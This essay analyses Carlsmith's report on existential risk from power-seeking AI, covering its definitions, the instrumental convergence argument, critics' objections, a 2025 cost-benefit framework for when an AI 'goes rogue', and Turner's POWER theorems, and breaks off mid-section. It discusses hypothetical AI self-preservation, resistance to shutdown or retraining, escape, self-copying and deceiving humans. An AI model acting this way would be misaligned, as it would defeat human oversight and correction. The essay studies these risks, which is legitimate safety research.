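# Joe Carlsmith's informal concept of power in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

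## The report, its argument and its definitions of power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a report on the possibility that advanced AI systems will seek power over humans, succeed, and leave humanity permanently disempowered. In this field, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent loss of control could also qualify. Carlsmith lays out the worry as an argument with six premises and gives each a probability. All six depend on the word "power", either directly or through another term built on it, and he defines "power" in one informal sentence in a footnote.

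Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Oxford. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's short online biography, *Joe Carlsmith*. At Open Philanthropy he joined, and later led, a team that examined and wrote down the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities, especially those about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalls that an early goal for the team was that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff should still be able to follow their picture of AI, and then either come to agree with it or point out the mistake. That goal is probably a large part of why the report is mostly ordinary prose, with numbered premises that a sceptic can reject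 one at a time.

Carlsmith put the draft online in April 2021 and asked for feedback. In the accompanying forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the views in the draft as rough, unstable, and his own rather than the institution's. He posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022 and revised it in August 2024. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. Oxford University Press published the collection in 2025.

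### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems: AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, they are good enough at important tasks to be dangerous, they make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what having more power would do for them. His premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible, and financially feasible, to build APS systems.
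2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they meet in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the effects will be large (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars).
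5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument and restates each premise as a free-standing claim, so readers comparing the two need to check which version is meant. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the premises come true, but his main reasoning does not depend on that date. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems outside human control impose on people, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

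### Power, and the systems that could seek it

The definition of power sits in footnote 15, attached to section 1.2.4. By power Carlsmith means "something like" whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", relative to the environment they are in. So he picks power out by its effects. Money is power in a city where it buys things, and it is close to useless to someone alone on an island. A tool that serves a single eccentric purpose is not power in this sense, however well it serves that purpose. The definition comes with no unit and no threshold, and Carlsmith gives no rule for deciding which of two agents has more power when one is rich and the other is well connected. (The same footnote has a pointer to a formal definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which plays little part in the argument.)

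In section 4.2, Carlsmith adds that one can think of power in terms of the number of "options" an agent has. If an agent prefers some outcomes to others, having more options makes it more likely, other things equal, that it can reach one it prefers. He suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking", presumably because the latter suggests greed and ambition. I read this as only an aid to intuition, because he never explains how to count options and a simple count would be misleading. For example, a thousand identical doors into the same empty room would count as a thousand options while giving an agent hardly any power.

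Carlsmith's examples clarify his concept of power more than his definition does. They include control over money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. He also lists acts that would count as power-seeking if nobody intended them, such as breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, deceiving humans about goals, resisting retraining, and taking over factories or laboratories.

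Carlsmith uses this notion of power to define two of the three properties of an APS system. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together. He concedes that the bar is imprecise, and that the link between a skill and real-world power can shift a great deal as society and technology change. He also deliberately sets the bar low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. His preferred sharper threshold is the point at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before then.

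Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith doesn't require a particular algorithm. A system qualifies if it uses a model of causes and effects to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, or does something close enough that observers can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. By that standard AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is an agentic planner, but thermostats and forest fires are not. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith left open whether GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, qualified, because no one could tell from its outputs alone whether anything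 like planning produced them.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. As a test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer two questions about as well as a human can: what difference extra computing power would make to it, and how things would go if it resisted being switched off. The system must also use this knowledge when it makes plans, so being able to answer both questions in conversation is not enough.

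Again, a system meets the standard if it really has such models, or something "close enough to make no predictive difference". Carlsmith therefore does not have to settle whether machines truly understand anything. He treats a system as knowing what a shutdown would do to its plans if it behaves in all relevant respects as though it knew. AlphaGo plans very well but does not meet the standard, because its models cover only the Go board. It has no representation of computers, electricity or people, so its plans cannot take into account how they affect its chances of winning. He thinks self-driving cars do not meet the standard either, though he says he has not looked into them closely. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and the two questions describe a roughly human level of it.

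### From unintended behaviour to misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith starts from behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and narrows this broad category to reach his central concept. The category has unclear boundaries. AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well, so its surprising moves count as intended at a higher level. It is harder to classify a power grab by a system whose designer expected that it might well happen, did not want it, and deployed the system anyway. Carlsmith counts this behaviour as unintended but says that the choice "isn't particularly principled". For inputs that nobody thought about, such as an asteroid impact, there may be no fact about what the designers intended. He leaves the notion vague and assumes that lying, stealing money, harming humans and resisting legitimate shutdown generally count as unintended.

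Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour "that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". If a system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers wish, but loses it by misjudging a share price, it has failed without being misaligned. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, he said that an employee who gives a bad presentation lacks competence, while one who cleverly steals the firm's money is competent at the wrong thing. He has no rigorous account of how to attribute a failure to objectives rather than other causes, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. If it proved unworkable, he would consider no longer talking about alignment and referring only to unintended, or just catastrophic, behaviour.

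Other philosophers define misalignment by a system's goals. Thorstad quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and compares this with the definition in Carlsmith's 2025 chapter, which keeps the 2021 wording. On the goal-based view, a system with slightly odd values is misaligned even if those values never affect what it does, whereas Carlsmith's definition requires that the system be disposed to act on them. His definition also makes alignment relative to the designer. If someone who cares only about making paperclips builds a machine with the same single aim, the machine is fully aligned with its builder as long as it keeps trying to make paperclips, even if that is bad for everyone else.

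Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour that consists of "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" which the designers did not intend and which stem from problems with the system's objectives. The "and" is loose, since Carlsmith's illustration treats either gaining or maintaining power as enough.

In that illustration, an AI system controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain kinds of storm. This behaviour is misaligned because it is unintended and results from the system's objectives. It could do serious harm if a storm hits in winter and people in town B heat their homes with electricity. But nothing in the description suggests that the system is trying to gain or keep power, and engineers who notice the problem can switch it off.

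Small changes to the case alter the verdict:

- Suppose the system is trying to supply both towns and cuts off town B because of a faulty reading from a sensor. This is a failure of competence, like the stock-market loss, and is not misaligned at all.
- Suppose it tries to hack into other computers, so as to calculate better how to get electricity to town A. Computing power is useful for a great many ends and nobody intended the system to take it. This is misaligned power-seeking.
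- Suppose it resists when people try to remove its control over the grid. It gains nothing new, but it is working to keep power it already has, and that counts as well.
- Suppose it is a full APS system that plans with great skill to favour town A, and simply never considers plans that involve seeking power. Carlsmith allows that such a system is possible. It would be misaligned without any misaligned power-seeking, and his case that this combination is unlikely (the instrumental convergence thesis) is a separate, empirical claim.

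The definition does not settle some cases. Suppose the system quietly fills a large bank of batteries outside town A before each storm. Stored energy helps with many objectives and the designers did not ask for it, so under the footnote's wording this looks like gaining power, though most engineers would call it bad scheduling. Carlsmith could reply that the label matters little here, because he already accepts that some misaligned power-seeking is not especially harmful or worrying. (One example, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions.) I think that reply works for the definition, but it means that the argument must rely on the damage figure in premise 4 and the word "disempowerment" in premise 5 to separate the trivial cases from the dangerous ones.

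### Full and practical PS-alignment

Good behaviour in one situation is little evidence of how a system would act in others, so Carlsmith also defines terms for behaviour across many situations. He calls a system fully PS-aligned ("PS" stands for power-seeking) if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. This includes inputs from situations as unlikely as a nuclear bomb, a large asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting a particular bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, and excludes only things like a change in the laws of physics. Inputs are information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Rewriting the system's internals does not count as an input, so a system can be fully PS-aligned even if such rewriting could make it seek power, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could change that.

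A system is practically PS-aligned if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. "Practically" refers only to this limit on inputs, and Carlsmith has no separate concept of "practical power".

Full PS-alignment implies practical PS-alignment, but not the reverse. For example, a grid controller that would hack into extra computers only in a storm stronger than any that ever arrives is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned. If the same software were moved to a stormier coast, it might no longer be practically PS-aligned, even though the system itself hadn't changed. Designers can therefore make a system practically PS-aligned either by shaping it to behave well on more inputs or by keeping it away from the inputs on which it would behave badly. Premise 3 concerns practical PS-alignment, which Carlsmith says is what we ultimately care about.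 He still regards a system that would seize power in some possible circumstances as a red flag about the whole project.

Both notions apply to the system with the capabilities it actually has. Some earlier writers had asked whether an AI's objectives would remain safe if it became all-powerful. Carlsmith doubts that this question generally has a definite answer. He is sceptical, for example, that there is any single "omnipotent version of my mom's dog". His definitions also allow a system to be aligned while sharing few of its designers' values. A cleaning robot need not know its owner's politics, and a system that shuts itself down safely when it meets an unfamiliar input could be fully aligned.

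### Why power-seeking, and why in ordinary words

Many AI failures involve no power-seeking. Carlsmith sets them aside because he finds it much harder to see how one could reach an existential scale before people noticed and corrected it. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. A capable power-seeking system, by contrast, would work against the people trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread or outthinking the people who are containing it. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to a power-seeking system, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

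This is a good reason for putting power-seeking first, but it is weaker where people have already given a system a great deal of power. A system that controlled a nuclear arsenal could do irreversible harm without seeking more power, and switching it off afterwards would not help. Carlsmith claims only that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, and he says there are other reasons to worry about AI.

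Carlsmith also avoids models of utility maximisation, which much earlier writing on the subject had used. In these models, an agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome, and it always picks the action with the highest expected number. He lists avoiding them among the ways his approach differs from that of others, along with trying to answer objections that critics had raised since machine learning became the prominent approach to AI. He does not argue the point at length, but his list of things he is *not* assuming about agentic planners makes the motive fairly clear. Their objectives need not exist anywhere as an explicit function, or be simple, long-term or constant from one situation to the next, and the planners need not plan all the time. If the argument applied only to perfect maximisers, a critic could answer that nobody is going to build one. Carlsmith's version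 covers messier systems, but it leaves much less to calculate with.

Near the start of the report, Carlsmith writes that he uses various concepts "it would be great to be more precise about". He adds that other worthwhile discussions share this fault, but that this "doesn't make the attending imprecisions innocuous", and that readers should watch for ways they might mislead. He is most worried about agency and planning, where he names muddy abstractions as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his could go wrong. He describes how a reader might accept that some future system "plans" and is "strategically aware" in a loose sense, and then make a prediction about its behaviour that only a much stronger sense would support.

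## Carlsmith's argument that misaligned agents will seek power, and the objections

Carlsmith's most important prediction is that a capable planner with flawed objectives will seek power. He states it in section 4.2 as a conditional, which he calls Instrumental Convergence. The hypothesis is that if an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour comes from strategically aware planning for flawed objectives, then by default it will not be fully PS-aligned either.

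The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound. A system falls short of full PS-alignment if it would seek power in an unintended way on even one physically possible input, and that input may never arrive. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still expect such systems to behave well in use. Carlsmith next considers how they would behave in practice, but he begins by granting that they have "at least some tendency" to seek power, which seems to imply more than seeking it on one unusual input.

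### What is true by definition and what is a prediction

Carlsmith gives his basic reasoning in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. Power helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives.
2. So some forms of power would probably help this system pursue its problematic objectives.
3. So the system has an incentive, other things equal, to gain or keep those forms of power.
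4. Because the system has strategic awareness, its models of the world are good enough to reveal this incentive.
5. Because it plans in pursuit of its objectives, it will by default act on the incentive in at least some circumstances.
6. Its designers did not intend this, and it stems from problems with the system's objectives, so it is misaligned power-seeking.

Only step 1 is true by definition, so Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" applies only to that step. If medicine is defined as whatever helps a wide variety of sick people recover, it follows that medicine is useful to the sick, but not that a particular pill is medicine, that it would help a particular patient, or that the patient will swallow it. Similarly, the claim that money, computing power and skilled labour help with very many objectives is a claim about the world, and Carlsmith presents it as one.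 Step 2 then moves from many agents to a single system, which could be an exception, and steps 4 and 5 concern what that system will notice and do. Carlsmith is therefore consistent when he adds that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and not a conceptual one. A reader may mistakenly carry the near-certainty of step 1 over to step 5.

Step 6 is needed because systems with good objectives also have reasons to seek power. An AI that runs a company, for example, has to bring in revenue. Carlsmith answers that good objectives can also cover which ways of gaining power are acceptable.

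### The kinds of power a system might seek

The idea is older than the report. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would have certain "drives" unless designers explicitly counteracted them, such as drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a list of "convergent instrumental goals", and Carlsmith takes five of them from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

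- **Self-preservation.** A system that continues to exist can keep working towards its objectives.
- **Goal-content integrity.** A system that stops others from changing its objectives will go on pursuing the ones it has now.
- **Cognitive improvement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
- **Technological development.** Better engineering makes it possible to build more kinds of things with fewer resources.
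- **Resource acquisition.** As the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises Bostrom's reasoning, a system could turn matter and energy into extra hardware, backups and protection, which would serve almost any goal.

Carlsmith adds that a system may have similar reasons to protect copies of itself, or other systems with similar enough objectives. He leaves out Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which is consistent with his wish to avoid that way of describing agents. Goal-content integrity does not quite fit his definition of power. Each agent benefits from keeping *its own* goals, so there is no common resource for different agents to compete over, as there is with money, which is useful to whoever holds it.

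Carlsmith's one experimental example is a game of hide and seek. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, the seekers learned to bring a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The ramp was of little direct use to the hiders, but they gained by keeping it from the seekers.

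This shows that training can produce resource-grabbing that nobody directly rewarded. But it is a weak test of the hypothesis, because Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much these AIs were planning, and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour. The trainers seem to have set up the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

### Reasons a misaligned planner might not seek power

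A system might plan well for a bad objective and never consider seizing power, like the grid controller that favours town A. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, because developers will presumably train hard against any power-seeking they can see, and this might also discourage systems from thinking about it. He replies that the system's planning would have to be "pruned" in a very particular way, which strikes him as "a delicate dance". The system would understand what power could do for it and use that same understanding to make plans, yet would have to keep skipping over this one fact.

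As a human parallel, Ben Garfinkel pointed out to Carlsmith that most people rarely consider plans that involve murder. Carlsmith answers that murder rarely serves people's objectives, partly because they care about not murdering, so they have little reason to think about it. He expects that people whose objectives it would serve, such as sociopaths in a lawless place, would consider it much more often. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about human psychology, and he admits that it might turn out to be easy to train AI systems to leave some kinds of plans out of consideration.

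An agent's objective might also be flawed without giving it a reason to seek power. The grid controller might consider hacking but reject it because its criteria give a very low score to any plan that involves unintended power-seeking. Carlsmith agrees that such systems could exist, but he thinks making them is about as hard as giving systems good objectives in general. Developers usually train on imperfect stand-ins for what they want, and training may instil some other goal that merely went along with good performance. He has more hope for short-term objectives, which leave less time to gain and use power. But companies will want AIs that pursue long-term projects, and training on long tasks may produce long-term objectives anyway.

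Critics also point out that most people are not especially power-hungry. The psychologist Steven Pinker joked that women are an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that whether someone seeks power depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as their goals. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and they are restrained by laws and moral scruples that might not restrain a powerful AI.

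The cheque example is a good reply to the claim that ordinary people don't want power. It helps less with the harder question of what they would do to get it, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody.

A final objection is that human ambition might be a product of evolution, which often rewarded it directly, and that AIs will not share that history. Carlsmith replies that this alone does not answer his argument, which is that AIs will seek power because power is useful, not because humans seek it. He adds that some AI training resembles evolution anyway. He finds it more forceful to object that evolution was not *trying* to produce agents without ambition, whereas developers can try and may find it fairly easy. He leaves this open here and goes on to discuss how hard it would be.

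### How far the definitions support the prediction

After these replies, Carlsmith says he is sympathetic to the hypothesis, but that his warning about muddy abstractions applies especially here. The hypothesis depends on the prediction that a system will, by default, seek power in a given circumstance if it would be planning for problematic objectives there, seeking power would promote those objectives, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He says he tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness.

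The more the definitions guarantee the prediction, the less we learn about the world from step 5, and the more the argument depends on whether companies will build systems that meet such a strong definition of APS. If a skilled AI ignored an easy chance to gain power, a defender could say that it wasn't really planning. That reply would save the hypothesis but make it cover fewer systems. Carlsmith does not go that far, since he allows that an APS system might overlook power.

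In a footnote, Carlsmith also tries to make the argument without assuming planning. If a system reliably brings about some outcome across many complicated situations, and that behaviour extends to a new situation in which power would help, we might expect the system to seek power there. He thinks this version is weaker if developers trained the system to bring about the outcome without visible power-seeking. He considers the argument strongest when it assumes something like planning.

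### Being useful and being pursued

Carlsmith's prediction also requires that seeking power would promote the system's objectives. This could mean that power serves one objective while damaging others, or that it serves the system's objectives on balance. If it serves them on balance, it would be unsurprising for a competent planner to seek power, but someone has to show that power has this net benefit. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes a related objection to Bostrom, whose argument he thinks needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

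Thorstad builds much of his June 2026 criticism on the gap between usefulness and pursuit. He finds two claims in a 2012 statement by Bostrom, and adds a third that he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** Some things would raise the chances of achieving an agent's final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
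- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's example of the cheque doesn't cover this case, because the cheque offers a lot of money at little risk without hurting anyone. Similarly, an AI for which power would be very useful might have other objectives that count heavily against disempowering humanity.

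The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also separates the thesis that power is useful for many goals from the thesis that superintelligent agents will pursue it, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows him. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would have some biases, including one towards leaving less to chance and one towards preserving its desires. Only the second of these is on Bostrom's list.

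Thorstad also argues that ordinary misalignment is not enough to cause catastrophe. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned by many definitions, but it is hardly a threat. A catastrophic AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed the loss. He doubts that known training failures will become that severe. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

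This is decent evidence that language models don't take instructions in a crudely literal way. It is much weaker evidence of how a capable agent would act, since GPT-4o only had to give a good answer in conversation. Carlsmith already expected in 2021 that advanced systems would understand what people want, and he thinks the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake.

Other parts of Carlsmith's text also answer Thorstad's objection. Carlsmith's hypothesis is about what systems will do, so he does not assume that they will seek power just because it would be useful to them. The amount of power-seeking comes in later, in premises 4 and 5, which are weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They concern *some* deployed systems, not a wide range of intelligent agents, and the power-seeking of many systems could add up to disempowerment even if none of them aimed at it. So Thorstad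 probably asks for more than the argument strictly needs, though anyone making forecasts about systems that don't exist yet needs some general reason to expect dangerous power-seeking from any of them.

Thorstad is right that Carlsmith's 2021 report does not explain how the incentive to seek power compares with a system's other motives. Those motives belong under "other things equal" in step 3, and Carlsmith says little about them beyond his remarks on human scruples and constraints.

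### The 2025 restatement

Carlsmith had conceded much of this before Thorstad's 2026 paper. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he called his report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs an AI would face, and credited Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and others with having pushed back along similar lines. He added that an AI's costs and benefits had been part of his picture from the start. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work, and he sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic and unintended ways:

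- **Agency:** The AI can plan, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it is coherent enough to carry them out, and it considers at least one plan that involves going rogue.
- **Motivation:** The AI cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** Given everything the AI cares about and all its options, going rogue is the better choice overall.

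The main addition is the incentive conditions, in which Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

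Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and does not assume that AIs strictly maximise expected value. As a simplification, though, an AI goes rogue when

p(G − C) + (1 − p)F > N

Here p is the agent's estimated chance of success, G is how much it values the power it would gain, C is how much it dislikes what it must do to get that power, F is the value it places on trying and failing, and N is the value of its best alternative.

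Bostrom imagines an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Whether takeover is its best option depends heavily on p, the probability that the attempt succeeds. Suppose the AI assigns a value of 1 to the paperclip's existence and 0 to its absence, and is 99.9% sure that it exists. The expected value of not attempting takeover, N, is then 0.999. If takeover has no drawbacks, is certain to succeed, and would remove all doubt, its expected value is 1, slightly higher than N. But if there is a 1% chance that the attempt fails and the paperclip is destroyed, the expected value of takeover falls to 0.99, and the AI does better not to attempt it.

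Carlsmith reads the classic argument as assuming an AI so capable that p is close to 1. Such an AI also has so many routes to power that it can find one its scruples don't rule out, so C is close to 0. The decision then depends only on whether G is greater than N, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough. If takeover is harder, or there are fewer routes to it, the AI's fear of failure and its scruples matter again.

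Even an overwhelmingly capable AI might not prefer to take over. Thorstad says most people find world domination unappealing, and Carlsmith's framework allows for an AI with the same preference, whose G would be low or even negative. The disagreement is then about which motives training will produce. Thorstad expects dangerous errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations. In the 2024 post, Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question whether developers can shape motives well enough. He cites Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that this is no reason to think a particular car won't run.

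Carlsmith expects capable AIs to meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, or come close, because companies want AIs that can carry out long projects on their own. He finds it much less clear that they will meet the incentive conditions. He still thinks we are probably heading for a world where human control depends on AIs not choosing to seek power, or on people limiting the AIs' options.

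The 2024 post also gives the example of someone who might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but who could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. They may not want the resulting wasteland, even if they have no scruples about killing. A kingdom is power by the definition in footnote 15, since ruling one helps with many objectives. But whether a particular agent would try to take it depends on the state it would be in afterwards and on what else that agent wants.

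## Whether power needs a formal measure: Turner's theorems and the informal concept

Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Alexander Turner in footnote 15 for "a more formal definition" of power, and in footnote 68, in the argument for instrumental convergence, for "a formal version of a similar argument". The footnotes give the years 2020 and 2019, but the bibliography has only one entry for Turner, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. Carlsmith presumably means that paper in both footnotes. He does not derive any of his six premises or his probabilities from its theorems, so a fatal error in the proofs would only require him to delete the two footnotes.

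The theorems still matter because most later attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power build on them. They also show what it would take to make Carlsmith's informal definition exact.

### Calculating POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from a view of power close to Carlsmith's, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They formalize it in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to the next state either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

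For any one reward function, an agent that always makes the best choices can collect a certain total from a given state, known as the optimal value. Averaging this over many reward functions gives a rough idea of how good it is to be in that state for an agent whose goal is unknown. Turner and colleagues then make two corrections. They subtract the reward for the starting state, since the agent has no control over being there, and they rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is their measure, POWER:

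POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, and V*(s, γ) is the optimal value from that state. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the modeller chooses.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In a permanent shutdown state with reward r, the agent collects r + γr + γ²r + …, which equals r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average value of r is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

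If the agent can move from a state to any of three permanent outcomes, its best choice is the one with the highest reward. The highest of three such random rewards is 3/4 on average, so the state has a POWER of 3/4. With two outcomes, its POWER would be 2/3, and with nine it would be 9/10.

POWER also handles the example of the thousand identical doors into one empty room, because if every door leads to the same permanent state, the agent's POWER is 1/2 however many doors there are. But an agent's POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution assigns a reward of 1 to being shut down and 0 to anything else, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1, and a state that leads only to other outcomes has a POWER of 0.

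### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Roughly, one action "tends" to be optimal over another if at least as many of these permutations make it optimal as make the other optimal.

For example, an agent at a fork can go left to permanent shutdown or right to a state where it can choose among three other permanent outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and a sufficiently patient agent goes right in the other 18.

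The proofs rely on symmetry. Suppose swapping the labels on some states would turn everything the agent can do on the left into part of what it can do on the right. Then the same swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left. Under this condition and some technical ones, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at any discount rate.

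Turner's main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. They therefore tend not to stay forever in any one state if others are available. Shutdown is often represented as a state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

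These results are proven, but their conditions are demanding. The agent has to behave optimally in a finite world whose state it can fully observe, and the symmetries have to be exact, so irregular randomness can easily break them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

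One of their less prominent results bears on Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition". In a small example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But when rewards are uniformly random, the action leading to *less* POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER keeps open every long-run outcome that the other does, but for most goals it is a detour. So even on a definition that ties power to achieving goals, it doesn't follow that most agents do best by getting more of it, which an informal argument could easily miss.

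### Where POWER and Carlsmith's concept differ

Carlsmith doesn't list or weight the "wide variety" of objectives he refers to, whereas POWER requires a distribution of goals. Having an explicit distribution is an advantage if someone can justify it. Giving every state an independent random reward is mathematically convenient, but under that assumption, caring about the position of one pebble is no more unusual than caring about money. Developers don't pick goals this way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking.

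POWER also measures what a perfect agent could do. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. So they define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible one.

They illustrate it with an agent choosing between two states. The left one leads to two outcomes, both easy to reach. The right one leads to three, but two of those require finding a single action among an astronomically large number. The right-hand state has more POWER in the original sense, but an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more real choice on the left. This second version is closer to Carlsmith's concern, which is power that a system can recognise using its own model of the world. But to calculate it, you would need to know what the system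 would do for every possible goal, which nobody knows for a large neural network.

The gap is widest for power over other people. Carlsmith's fifth premise says that humanity *loses* power. POWER describes one agent's prospects in an environment, and an agent can improve its prospects without making anyone else's worse. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Thorstad adds that the philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished three senses of disempowerment that might matter to the argument, and that POWER matches none of them.

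### Thorstad's objections and Turner's later view

Thorstad announced five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad concentrates on Turner's model and makes three objections.

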